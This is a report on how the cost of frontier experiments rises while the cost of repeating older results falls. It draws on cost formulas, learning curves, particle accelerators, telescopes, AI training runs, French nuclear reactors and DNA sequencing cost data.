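# The rising cost of new experimental frontiers and the falling cost of repeating old ones

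## How can the newest experiment cost more while old ones get cheaper?

In many fields of science and engineering, the most advanced machine costs more than its predecessor, while the cost of repeating an older experiment falls, sometimes by a factor of thousands. This has happened over long periods in particle accelerators, telescopes, DNA sequencing and artificial intelligence. A single cost formula produces both trends, even though they seem to conflict.

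Language models are a recent example. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2, a program that learned to continue text, for about $43,000 at the computer rental prices of the time. By January 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy could train a model that beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests in about three hours for roughly $73, according to a note of his that Willison (2026) reproduced. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years. Meanwhile, the cost of the most expensive training run rose from under a million dollars a decade ago to hundreds of millions by July 2026, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses inflation-adjusted estimates from the research group Epoch AI. It has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. These estimates are uncertain, but the rise is far too large for the uncertainty to reverse it.

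The *frontier* is the highest performance anyone has reached in a field at a given date. *Frontier cost* is the cost of reaching a level of performance for the first time. *Reproduction cost* is the cost today of reaching a level that was once the frontier. A reproduction has to match the old result but can use a different method. Karpathy's model counts because it reached the old score, even though he used newer chips and better training techniques.

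*Established capacity* means the existing machines, factories, services and data that people can buy, hire or use without inventing anything. Karpathy's $73 pays for three hours on a computer with eight specialised AI chips. Anyone repeating his run can rent such a computer without first designing a chip or building a data centre.

### One formula for both trends

Let x stand for performance, on a scale where the frontier at the start is x = 1, and let t be the number of years since then. Suppose that reaching performance x at time t costs

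C(x, t) = C₀ · x^a · e^(−bt)

C₀ is the cost of the frontier experiment at the start. The exponent a describes how steeply cost climbs with performance at any one date. Doubling performance doubles the cost when a = 1 and quadruples it when a = 2. The rate b describes how fast any fixed performance gets cheaper through better parts, better methods and practice in production (including Wright's law, under which unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative output). If the frontier advances at rate g, it stands at x = e^(gt) after t years.

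To get the reproduction cost of the original experiment, hold x at 1:

C(1, t) = C₀ · e^(−bt)

This falls at rate b. To get the frontier cost, put the moving frontier in place of x:

C(e^(gt), t) = C₀ · e^((a·g − b)t)

The cost of the newest experiment changes at rate a·g − b. It rises when a·g is larger than b, which means that higher performance adds to the cost faster than progress reduces it. Old experiments get cheaper whether or not the cost of the newest one is rising.

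Here is an example with invented numbers: a = 1, b = 0.3, g = 0.5, and a first experiment that costs $100 million.

| Year | Frontier performance | Cost of the frontier experiment | Cost of repeating the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 5 | 12 | $272 million | $22 million |
| 10 | 148 | $739 million | $5 million |

The cost of the frontier experiment rises about 22% each year, while the cost of repeating the original falls about 26%. Once an experiment is no longer at the frontier, its cost falls at the same rate as the original's, so the experiment that cost $272 million in year 5 costs about $61 million in year 10.

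The rate g depends partly on how much funders are willing to spend. If the funders in this example never paid more than $100 million for an experiment, the frontier would still advance at the rate b/a = 0.3, and performance after ten years would be 20 times the original instead of 148 times. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) names the two benefits of falling costs in AI. The *access effect* is that more people can afford a given performance, and the *performance effect* is that a given budget buys more performance. Frontier cost rises only when someone spends more to get a larger improvement than the performance effect provides on the same budget.

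### Fitting the formula to real machines

Physicists rank particle accelerators largely by collision energy, measured in giga-electronvolts (GeV). Tigner (2001), in *Does Accelerator-Based Particle Physics Have a Future?*, estimated that the cost per GeV of proton machines fell about tenfold over 40 years. The energy frontier rose almost 2,000-fold in that time, so new facilities cost about 200 times as much. With a = 1, this gives b ≈ 0.058 and g ≈ 0.19. Tigner did not adjust these figures for inflation, but estimated that doing so would reduce the later costs by another factor of ten. In real terms, cost per GeV fell about a hundredfold and the cost of a frontier facility rose about twentyfold.

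Estimating b from cost per GeV is hard because comparing a large new machine with a small old one mixes technical progress with any saving from building bigger. Tigner's uncorrected figures fit a = 1 and b = 0.058, but they fit a = 0.7 and b = 0 about equally well, and in that case rebuilding the old machine 40 years later would save nothing. His component prices do point to real progress. Superconducting wire for magnets cost about $3 per kiloamp-metre in 1982 and $1 by 2001, a more than fivefold fall after inflation. But separating a from b requires comparing machines of different sizes from the same period, and machines of similar size from different periods.

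Telescopes come closer to this. Stahl and Allison (2020), in *Parametric Cost Model for Ground and Space Telescopes*, fitted a formula of the same form to 47 telescopes, with extra terms for wavelength, operating temperature and whether the telescope goes into space. In their fit, cost rises with mirror diameter to the power 1.7 and falls by about 2.8% a year, which halves it roughly every 25 years. However, in a subset containing only the first ground telescope of each size, the diameter exponent dropped from 1.5 to 1.3 when they left the year of development out of the formula, because newer telescopes tend to be both larger and cheaper for their area.

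By their formula, a telescope identical to Hubble should cost about 25% of the original in 2025, and one identical to the much newer Webb about 60%. Their values also imply that the cost of a record-size telescope rises whenever the record mirror diameter doubles in less than about 42 years. The uncertainty for any single telescope is nearly 50%, so these figures are rough.

The rate b does not stay constant for long either. Tigner's 1981 chart of proton machines shows sharp drops in cost where new techniques arrive, so a smooth e^(−bt) is at best an average over several such drops. In 1973 Panofsky reported that accelerator energies had grown more than 100,000-fold in forty years, while the cost of the machines had varied by a factor of only ten to a hundred. Each new accelerator technology had brought both higher energy and a lower cost per unit of energy, so a·g had stayed fairly close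 to b. Tigner (1981), in *Accelerator R/D in the U.S. High Energy Physics Program*, estimated that over 50 years energy had risen ten-million-fold and cost per unit of energy had fallen about a millionfold, which makes a frontier machine about ten times more expensive. The rise he reported twenty years later was steeper, by either the 200-fold or the twentyfold figure.

AI hardware shows the same pattern at a much faster pace. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that from 2019 to 2025 the performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year, while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year. With a = 1, b is about 0.27, close to its value in the invented example, but g is about 0.92.

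### Why the first one is so expensive

In the formula, cost falls smoothly from the first day. Often, though, it drops sharply between the first copy and the second, even with no wait between them. The Human Genome Project, an international effort, finished the first reference sequence of human DNA in 2003. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that producing it cost between $500 million and $1 billion, and that a second one, made in 2003 with the methods then available, would have cost about $50 million. Nobody made that second sequence, so the figure is hypothetical, but it suggests a tenfold to twentyfold saving just from not being first.

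Much of the difference in cost comes from development. Before the genome teams could sequence on a large scale, they had to map the genome to know where the pieces belonged. The mapping probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to NHGRI. Builders of a first machine also have to order custom parts that no supplier yet makes in quantity, and they have to pay for failed attempts.

AI companies spend heavily on attempts of this kind. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10% of it went on the final training runs behind released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. A competitor that learns from others which ideas worked should be able to skip much of that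 work, but the evidence that followers do this is weak. Of two smaller Chinese companies in the comparison, MiniMax put about 23% of its research computing into final runs, which fits the idea, but Z.ai put in about 12%, close to OpenAI's share.

Frontier machines also cost more because they are often one of a kind, so a single project pays for the whole design. Suppose a machine costs $90 million to design and $10 million to build (these numbers are also invented). A single machine would cost $100 million, but if the builders made ten, the design cost would be shared and each would cost $19 million.

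New technology also tends to work badly at first. Hess's review for the research organisation RAND found that innovative process plants, such as chemical works and refineries, typically take four or five years to fix basic performance problems. Cost estimates for such projects are unreliable too. *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979) lists the degree of innovation among the main sources of error, along with vague early designs and later changes to them.

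### Unit, machine and project

People often compare different kinds of cost. "The cost of sequencing a genome" might mean the price of one person's sequence, the price of the machine that produces it, or the budget of a whole project.

The Human Genome Project cost the United States about $2.7 billion. By late 2015, a draft human genome cost less than $1,500 at the centres that NHGRI funded. The almost two-million-fold difference is a poor measure of how much cheaper sequencing became, because the $2.7 billion also paid for new technology, work on the genomes of other organisms, bioethics research and management. The laboratories of 2015 were also making a rougher product, a draft that they compared with the finished reference sequence instead of building a new reference from scratch.

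According to NHGRI's *Cost Categories*, the published cost per genome includes labour, chemicals and a share of the price of the sequencing instruments, which is spread over three years. It leaves out technology development and most of the analysis of the results. A laboratory that already has a busy sequencer can come close to the published figure. A laboratory that wants a single genome and owns no sequencer has to buy a whole machine or pay somebody else's price, which NHGRI notes can be higher or lower than the actual cost.

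Other cost comparisons need the same care. According to Stahl and Allison, telescopes make up only about 5 to 15% of the cost of a space mission, so building a new Hubble telescope for a quarter of the original cost would not cut the cost of the whole mission to a quarter. In AI, Karpathy's $73 is the price of one training run on a rented machine. The hardware of Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, cost about $7 billion. The AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

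### The question about AI

People disagree about how much an AI system far more intelligent than any human could achieve, and how fast. Some think such intelligence could bring decisive power almost by itself. Others think the system would have to wait for new instruments, as human scientists do. Much of the disagreement is about whether the system would face frontier costs or reproduction costs.

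*Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science* (1996), by the philosopher Rescher, argues that major scientific findings need frontier machines. If new knowledge and power need them too, then cost and construction time limit even a very intelligent system. Tigner estimated that a frontier accelerator takes 5 to 20 years to develop and build. Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026) reports that the next one CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, hopes to build would cost 15.3 billion Swiss francs (about $19 billion) and could start collecting data around 2045. Slightly more than a third of the money would go on digging a 91 km tunnel. A brilliant designer might find a better collider, or a way to do without one, but building this one would still require digging the tunnel.

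If existing machines can do the experiment, cost and construction time limit the system much less. Other people have already paid to develop these machines, and many can be rented by the hour.

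## Why does repeating an old experiment get cheaper, and when does it not?

In the cost formula above, any fixed level of performance gets cheaper at a rate b, but the formula doesn't explain why. The oldest explanation is practice. In 1936 Theodore Wright reported that the cost of an aeroplane fell as manufacturers built more of them. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many other products, from transistors to beer.

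### Practice, counted in doublings

Wright's law relates the cost of a unit to the number of units that people have made so far:

c = c₁ · N^(−w)

Here c₁ is the cost of the first unit, N is cumulative production, and w measures how strongly cost responds to experience. Each doubling of N multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). The *learning rate* is the fraction of the cost that each doubling removes, 1 − 2^(−w). A graph of the formula is called a *learning curve* or experience curve.

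Early studies put the learning rate at about 20%, so w is about 0.32. After ten doublings, the 1,024th unit costs about 11% as much as the first (0.8¹⁰). Another ten doublings would bring the cost down to about 1%, but that takes more than a million units.

When people build a machine only once or twice, the learning curve has little chance to lower its cost. With a 20% learning rate, the cost per machine falls by 20% each time the total number built doubles, so the second costs 80% as much as the first, the third 70% and the fourth 64%. At one machine every 20 years, ten doublings would take about 20,000 years.

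How much new production lowers the cost per unit depends on its size relative to past production. If a factory has made 1,000 units, making another 100 cuts the unit cost by 3%. If it has made only 10, the same 100 units cut it by 54%. This is why even a one-off machine can benefit from practice in making its parts. A large collider contains thousands of similar magnets, so the last magnet can cost far less than the first.

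### Production or time?

The main rival to Wright's law is a generalised form of Moore's law. Gordon Moore, who later ran the chip company Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. In the generalised form, the cost of a technology falls exponentially with time, however many units people make, as in the reproduction cost formula C₀ · e^(−bt). If people stop making a product, its cost therefore keeps falling under Moore's law, whereas it stops falling under Wright's.

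In practice they are hard to tell apart. Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially at rate r, so that N = N₀ · e^(rt). Wright's law then becomes

c = c₁ · N₀^(−w) · e^(−wrt)

This is Moore's law with b = w·r, as Sahal pointed out in 1979. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues estimated b, w and r separately for 51 products. The table shows five of these products, with all rates continuous and per year, like b.

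| Product | Growth of cumulative production (r) | w | Learning rate | w·r | Measured fall in cost (b) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors | 0.58 | 0.85 | 44% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| DRAM memory chips | 0.63 | 0.68 | 38% | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Solar panels | 0.32 | 0.38 | 23% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Wind turbines | 0.36 | 0.07 | 5% | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Isopropyl alcohol | 0.023 | 1.68 | 69% | 0.039 | 0.039 |

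The last two columns nearly agree. They differ most for wind turbines, whose production grew erratically. But the 69% learning rate for isopropyl alcohol is hard to believe as a measure of practice. Its cumulative production was growing so slowly that it would have taken 30 years to double, and the data cover only nine years. Its cost fell by about 4% a year. Under Wright's law, the whole fall comes from a small increase in experience, but something else was probably making isopropyl alcohol cheaper.

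Cumulative production tends to follow a smooth exponential even when yearly production does not, because each year's output is a small addition to a large total. According to a formula derived by Lafond and colleagues, if production grows by about 10% a year with random ups and downs, the growth of the cumulative total has only about a twentieth of the variance of yearly production growth. When cumulative production grows this smoothly, its effect on cost is hard to distinguish from the effect of time, so the data give little help in choosing between the laws.

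### How good are the forecasts?

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They fitted each formula to the data up to a past year and compared its forecasts with later data. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's was close behind. A formula that used only annual production, and so allowed for economies of scale but not for accumulated practice, did worse over short periods, which suggests that practice matters in addition to scale. However, annual production rarely fell much in their data, and cases where it did would have been a better test. A formula that combined Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

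The square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, grew by about 0.025 for each extra year of forecasting. For example, using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. That is an error of about a factor of two after 11 years and a factor of five after 21. The size of the errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting formulas.

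Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explained why errors grow in this way. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend. Each year it moves by the trend plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate instead of cancelling out. If the shocks have standard deviation K, and a forecaster estimates the trend from the last m yearly changes, the expected squared error τ years ahead is

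K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from getting the trend wrong. The second is larger whenever τ is greater than m. Farmer and Lafond made more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each from six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon roughly as in this formula, but were larger because a shock in one year tends to be followed by a similar one in the next. They then used all the data on solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, and forecast that the fall would continue, with about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

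For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, they found some evidence that progress was slightly slower than the trend. But *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of forecasting methods, describes a test on six energy technologies in which expert judgement and formulas based on Moore's and Wright's laws all tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

When Lafond and colleagues compared Wright's law with Moore's law, they gave Wright's a large advantage by supplying the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would not have. It still did only slightly better. So a simple time trend is about as good for forecasting the cost of an old experiment in ten years, provided that production keeps growing as it has. If production suddenly sped up, costs would fall faster under Wright's law but at the same rate as before under Moore's. Nagy and colleagues had too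 few such cases to tell which law is right.

### Does making more cause the fall?

Costs fall as cumulative production rises, but Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established that production causes the fall. Lower costs could also increase production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

A product can appear to follow Wright's law even if its makers have learned nothing from practice. Suppose that it gets cheaper at rate b purely because of outside scientific progress, and that each 1% fall in price raises sales by 3%. Production then grows at rate 3b, and so does cumulative production in the long run. Fitting Wright's law to these data gives w = b/3b, or about 0.33, which is a learning rate of 21%, close to the classic figure.

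Costs may also fall because of expected production rather than past production, since a company that expects large sales may spend more on research. Lafond and colleagues cite Funk and Magee, who noted that technologies can improve significantly before much production experience has accumulated. None of this rules out learning by doing. Forecasts based on cumulative production are better than those based on annual production, which is some evidence for it. I expect several causes contribute in most cases, but their separate effects are hard to measure from a short series in which everything grows at once.

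Farmer and Lafond's choice of technologies is also a problem. They started with 66 and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 13 they dropped include nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 13% a year in their data, as well as crude oil, petrol, maize and onshore gas pipelines. Dropping them makes sense in a study of how well people can forecast improving technologies, but the remaining 53 cannot show how often technologies improve.

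Even the original 66 series probably overstate it. Most come from a database whose makers collected whatever published figures they could find, and a product that stayed too expensive to sell seldom leaves a long cost record. Many of the series are for chemicals and come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group on experience curves. Lafond and colleagues, who used much of the same data, warn of a "strong sample bias" and think the early 20% estimates almost certainly reflect one too.

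### Savings that need no practice

When someone repeats an old result with a new method, that method starts its own learning curve and can become cheaper than the old one even if it costs more at first. Suppose the old method costs $100 per unit after 1,000 units, the new one costs $150 per unit after 10, and both have a 20% learning rate. After another 100 units of each, the old method costs $97 per unit and the new one $69.

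Mass markets also make old experiments cheaper to repeat. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year for almost four decades, mainly because of demand from outside science. Cheaper electronics can make even a one-of-a-kind detector cheaper to rebuild, although the laboratory's own order adds almost nothing to cumulative transistor production.

Old equipment can also be cheap to use because its owner has finished paying for it. For example, a $10 million machine that performs 1,000 tests a year might cost $1 million a year to run. If the owner spreads the purchase price over five years, each test costs $3,000 during that time and $1,000 afterwards. This saving lasts only until the machine wears out. The owner also doesn't have to pass the saving on, and when capacity is scarce the price may rise, as it sometimes has for older chips.

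Finally, an imitator knows that the thing is possible and can often examine a working example. In 1981 Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner published the first empirical study of how much this saves. As Mansfield later described it in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, they collected data on 48 new products from American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies. Competitors had already imitated 34 of them, and the innovating companies estimated what imitating the other 14 would take.

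On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. The cost ratio varied widely, and for about half the products it was either below 40% or above 90%. For one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original innovation. This was often because the innovator had know-how, gained from long experience with similar products, that its patents did not disclose. A lack of such *tacit knowledge*, which people have but have not written down, also delayed laboratories that tried to copy an early laser.

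Patents made less difference. The companies estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11%, though by about 30% for prescription drugs. Competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper, because the innovator would have had to reveal what it was keeping secret.

A saving of 35% is about what two doublings achieve at a 20% learning rate, and far smaller than the tenfold to twentyfold saving that NHGRI estimated for a second human genome in 2003. One likely reason is that Mansfield and his colleagues counted everything an imitator had to spend to reach the market, including factories, equipment and the start of marketing. NHGRI's hypothetical second genome would have been sequenced in existing laboratories with existing methods. Knowing that something is possible makes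 it cheaper to copy, but the saving is much smaller if the copyist has to build a factory first.

### Forgetting how to build an airliner

In Wright's law, experience never disappears. Real companies lose staff, and the people who remain get out of practice. One way to allow for this is to let a fraction of experience fade each year. If E is the useful experience at the start of a year, q is the year's output and δ is the share of experience that survives, then

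E(next year) = δ·E + q

With constant output, useful experience, E, levels off at q/(1 − δ). If 30% of it is lost each year, it levels off at about 3.3 years' worth of output, and the cost then stops falling even though the factory keeps producing. If output then halves and stays there, useful experience eventually halves too, which raises the cost by 25% at a 20% learning rate.

The economist Lanier Benkard argued in 2000 that something like this had happened at Lockheed, which built the L-1011 TriStar airliner. After production slowed in the 1970s, later planes needed more labour than an ordinary learning curve would imply. Benkard attributed this to organisational forgetting, in which a company as a whole loses production experience.

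Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, think this explanation overstates the role of forgetting. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed costs at McDonnell Douglas, a rival manufacturer, in the 1980s. According to Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, the three compared costs before and after strikes at both companies and found that costs rose slightly around the strikes and soon returned to normal. They concluded that individual workers had got a little out of practice but the companies had not forgotten how to build planes.

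Strikes are a weak test of forgetting, however, because supervisors and managers keep working and most of the strikers come back. A slump that lasts for years, with lay-offs and retirements, could do much more damage. Stronger evidence comes from a model of production that included parts shortages, strikes and grounded aircraft, whose owners sometimes need parts from unfinished planes. The model closely matched the costs of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80, including a rise when the company increased output to meet new orders. The evidence is weaker for the L-1011, the plane Benkard had studied, because the researchers had no data on its parts shortages and used a substitute measure. Even for that plane, forgetting explained less of the costs once the other factors were included.

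How long the extra cost lasts depends on its cause. A parts shortage ends when suppliers catch up, but a company that has lost its skills has to pay to relearn them.

### French reactors

Between 1971 and 1999 France built 58 pressurised-water reactors, in conditions that should have helped costs fall with experience. A single state utility, EDF, ordered them in large batches of standard designs and managed construction with thousands of its own engineers, and safety rules were stable. But in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, Grubler (2009) found that construction costs, adjusted for inflation, rose from about 4,300 francs per kilowatt in the mid-1970s to 14,500 for the last reactors, a factor of about 3.4. In the title of the journal version, *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, Grubler (2010) calls this a case of "negative learning by doing".

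Grubler had no cost figures for individual reactors, so he divided EDF's total construction spending in each year among the reactors under construction, using assumptions about how spending on a reactor is spread over the building period. He tried 24 combinations of data and assumptions. Even between his highest estimate for 1974 and his lowest for the last reactors, the cost rose 2.5 times.

But the reactors changed over time. The first 34 produced 900 megawatts each and used a design licensed from the American company Westinghouse. The next 20 produced 1,300 megawatts each, with more and more French changes to the design, and the last four were a new French model of 1,500 megawatts. EDF expected larger reactors to be cheaper per kilowatt, but construction sites became more complex and new designs brought new technical problems. The average building time doubled, from 63 months for the first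 series to 126 for the last. Orders also fell sharply after 1981, partly because planners had overestimated demand. In 1973 they forecast that France would use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used 430.

In 2012 the French Court of Auditors published reactor construction costs that allowed a better estimate of how much they had risen. Using these figures, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2015), in *Revisiting the Cost Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power*, found a smaller rise than earlier studies had. They found that larger reactors cost more, but that costs fell with experience of building the same type of reactor and that standardisation had brought significant savings.

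Grubler's figures for France combine the cost of repeating a design with the cost of moving to a new one. If Escobar Rangel and Lévêque are right, repeating a design got cheaper, but France lost much of the benefit by changing designs. The case is still a warning, because France changed designs despite having unusually good conditions for repeating them.

It is also unclear how far the lesson applies elsewhere. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* reports that the main studies of the United States and France cover less than a third of the reactors built worldwide between 1960 and 2010.

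### What a continuing fall requires

The most basic requirement in the relation b = w·r is that people keep making the product. If production stays constant, the cost per unit falls more and more slowly. A factory that makes the same number of units every year doubles its cumulative output between years 10 and 20, but needs another twenty years to double it again. With a 20% learning rate, the cost per unit falls by about 3% a year after ten years and by about 1% a year after thirty. For practice alone to keep the cost falling at a constant rate, production must grow exponentially, which no market can sustain forever.

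Demand also has to be steady enough for companies to keep skilled workers and for suppliers to stay in business. France began building Flamanville 3, its next reactor after the original 58, in 2007 after a long gap. EDF planned to spend €3.3 billion, but by October 2019 its estimate had reached €12.4 billion. Enerdata's *Flamanville-3 nuclear project's cost may rise by €6.7bn (France)* reports that the Court of Auditors then put the possible total at €19.1 billion, including €4.2 billion of extra financing costs. Flamanville 3 was also a new and larger design, so lost skills can explain only part of the overrun.

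Inputs set a lower limit on cost. Suppose a product needs $10 of raw material and the first unit takes another $90 of work. After ten doublings at a 20% learning rate, the work costs about $10 and the whole product about $20. More practice cannot bring the total below $10 unless the makers use less material or the material gets cheaper. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) contrasts technologies, which tend to get cheaper, with commodities, which often do not. According to Farmer and Lafond, the price of coal has gone up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, while the cost of building coal power stations has dropped considerably since the early twentieth century.

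For the cost to fall, the requirements also have to stay the same. Farmer and Lafond note that making electricity cleaner and safer has added to the cost of coal and nuclear power. Someone who repeats an old experiment may likewise have to follow newer safety or environmental rules.

These conditions apply mainly to building new machines. Owners of existing machines need only enough skill, parts and customers to keep them running. In France, the cost of operating the reactors stayed roughly flat while the cost of building them climbed.

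## What do DNA sequencers show?

DNA sequencing helps separate the effect of practice on cost from the effect of new methods. For two decades, NHGRI tracked the cost and output of the laboratories it funded, and those laboratories changed their method partway through.

Sequencing means finding the order of the four chemical bases, written A, C, G and T, along a piece of DNA. A human genome has about 3 billion bases, too many to read in one go, so laboratories break the DNA into fragments, read those, and use a computer to work out how they fit together. In the Sanger method, which the Human Genome Project used, enzymes copy a fragment many times and stop at random positions. A machine sorts the copies by length in a thin glass tube and reads the last base of each from its coloured dye. This reads 500 to 600 bases per fragment, but each tube handles only one fragment at a time. Second-generation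 machines fix millions of fragments to a surface, copy them all one base at a time and take a picture after each step. At first most read only a few dozen bases per fragment, and later about 75 to 150, but they read so many fragments in parallel that each base cost far less.

### From $95 million to $525

According to NHGRI, sequencing a human-sized genome cost about $95 million in September 2001 and about $525 in May 2022, the last date in its series. The cost fell 180,000-fold in just under 21 years, halving every 14 months on average. In the cost formula, b is about 0.59, slightly higher than for transistors. As of November 2026, Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing*, which republishes the series, still had no figures later than 2022. Adjusting the figures for inflation would make the fall about 1.6 times larger.

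The average hides a very uneven fall. Most of the costs below come from *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, a history of the series by Wetterstrand and LoTempio. (Their table has $562 for May 2022, but its later rows seem to have slipped out of line with their dates.)

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Average time to halve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million | $7.1 million | 20 months |
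| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,700 | 5 months |
| October 2011 to April 2015 | $7,700 | $4,200 | 4 years |
| April to July 2015 | $4,200 | $1,360 | 2 months |
| July 2015 to May 2022 | $1,360 | $525 | 5 years |

The break comes in January 2008, when the data switch from Sanger sequencing to second-generation machines. The drop in 2015 came with the HiSeq X Ten from Illumina, whose machines by then dominated the field. Its chemistry was largely unchanged, and the saving came from running many machines side by side. Outside these two episodes, costs fell more slowly than in the last years of Sanger sequencing.

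### How much of the fall was practice?

Wetterstrand and LoTempio also list how much DNA the laboratories had sequenced in total by each date, so we can fit Wright's law. Between September 2001 and October 2007 the total grew 35-fold, or about five doublings, while the cost fell 13-fold. That is a learning rate of about 40%. The true rate was probably higher, because the total leaves out what the laboratories sequenced before they began reporting. If they had sequenced 20,000 megabases before then (a megabase is a million bases), the rate would be 48%.

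From October 2007 to April 2008 the cost per megabase fell by 96%, from $397 to $15, which is more than practice can explain. The total grew by 78% over the same period, which at a 40% learning rate should have cut the cost by about a third. The cost per genome fell by only 81%, because short fragments are harder to place and NHGRI therefore assumed that laboratories would have to read each base 30 times on average instead of 6.

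However, the change was less sudden than it looks on the graph. Second-generation machines appeared in 2005, but NHGRI left them out of the cost curve until 2008, so some of the early practice with them came before they entered the data.

Any estimate of the new method's contribution depends on a guess about what would have happened without it. If the Sanger trend had continued, with the cost halving every 20 months, a genome would have cost about $14,000 in May 2022, 27 times the actual cost. On this assumption, the new machines account for about 5 of the 17.5 halvings since 2001.

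But if practice drove the Sanger trend, the trend would have continued only as long as output kept growing exponentially, and few people could have paid for that much sequencing at Sanger prices. If laboratories had instead kept sequencing the same amount each year as in 2007, then at a 40% learning rate a genome would still have cost about $2.5 million in 2022, and the new machines would account for about 12 of the 17.5 halvings. So the new machines' share is between a quarter and 70%, depending on the assumption. The higher figure seems closer to the truth, since much of the later practice happened only because the new machines had made sequencing affordable.

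In the two slow periods, from 2011 to early 2015 and from mid-2015 to 2022, the data give a learning rate of about 27%, not far from the classic 20%. These rates are rough because reported costs vary a lot from quarter to quarter, and because the machines' makers also learned from customers whose output NHGRI did not count.

### What the cost per genome leaves out

NHGRI's figures leave out technology development, most of the analysis, quality control, the management of individual projects and computer equipment. In the first few years, however, the laboratories' reports included technology and software development, so a small part of the early fall in cost may come from a change in accounting.

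The genome priced in the early figures was also hypothetical, because until 2009 most of the DNA that these laboratories sequenced was not human. NHGRI took the average cost of sequencing a megabase, whatever species it came from, and multiplied it by the size of a human genome in megabases and the number of times each base had to be read. For September 2001 this gives $5,292 × 3,000 × 6, or about $95 million.

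Real projects could cost more than the series indicates. The dog genome, published in 2005, is about as large as the human one and cost about $30 million to sequence. In the series, a genome of this size cost $13.8 million in October 2005. The figures differ partly because the laboratories did some of the dog sequencing earlier, when costs were higher.

The last few figures are based on very little sequencing. The laboratories produced enough data for about 18,000 human genomes in the three months to November 2019, but only enough for 23 in the final three months of the series. The output of the last two quarters is also identical, which suggests that someone divided a half-year total by two. The $525 figure is therefore a weak guide to what a busy laboratory was paying in 2022.

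It is also the cost of a genome for research. Clinical standards are considerably higher, and a cancer study can require laboratories to read each base more than 90 times, which triples the amount of sequencing.

### The cheap genome depends on the expensive one

Since 2008 the series has shown the estimated cost of *re-sequencing*, which means comparing a person's DNA with an existing reference genome. The computer finds where each fragment matches the reference and notes the differences. Without a reference, it would have to work out the order from the overlaps between fragments. That is hard with short fragments because the human genome has many repeated stretches, and when a repeat is longer than the fragments, many of them fit equally well in several places. NHGRI notes that a laboratory without a reference would have to read each base more times than is assumed in the series.

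Wetterstrand and LoTempio therefore write that "the $1000 genome is really the $1000 alignment". They call the cost history circular, because the high cost of the first genome made the later ones cheap. In this report's terms, $525 is not quite a reproduction cost, since it does not pay for an independent reference genome of the old quality. Most users don't need one, because the existing reference is free to download and has become part of established capacity, like the machines.

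This is another reason not to measure the fall in cost from the Human Genome Project's entire $2.7 billion budget, which also paid for much besides sequencing. NHGRI estimates that the first draft sequence cost about $300 million worldwide and that finishing it cost another $150 million. The cost has fallen about 570,000-fold from that of the draft alone, and about 95,000-fold from the $50 million that a second genome would have cost in 2003. The second figure still compares a finished genome with a draft. NHGRI estimates that in 2006 a draft cost about $14 million and a finished genome would have cost at least $20 to $25 million.

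### Prices in late 2026

Since the NHGRI series ended, most public figures have come from companies that sell sequencers. Illumina (2025) gives a price of $1,000 per genome in 2015 and about $200 in 2025, which is a halving every 4.3 years. Its competitors advertise lower prices:

- Ultima Genomics had promised an $80 genome with an earlier version of its technology. On 20 October 2026 Ultima Genomics (2026) announced an upgrade "enabling the $60 genome".
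- Element Biosciences promised $100 with its VITARI machine, which it planned to launch in the second half of 2026, according to SanDiegOmics' *Element Joins the High-Throughput Market with the VITARI Platform*.
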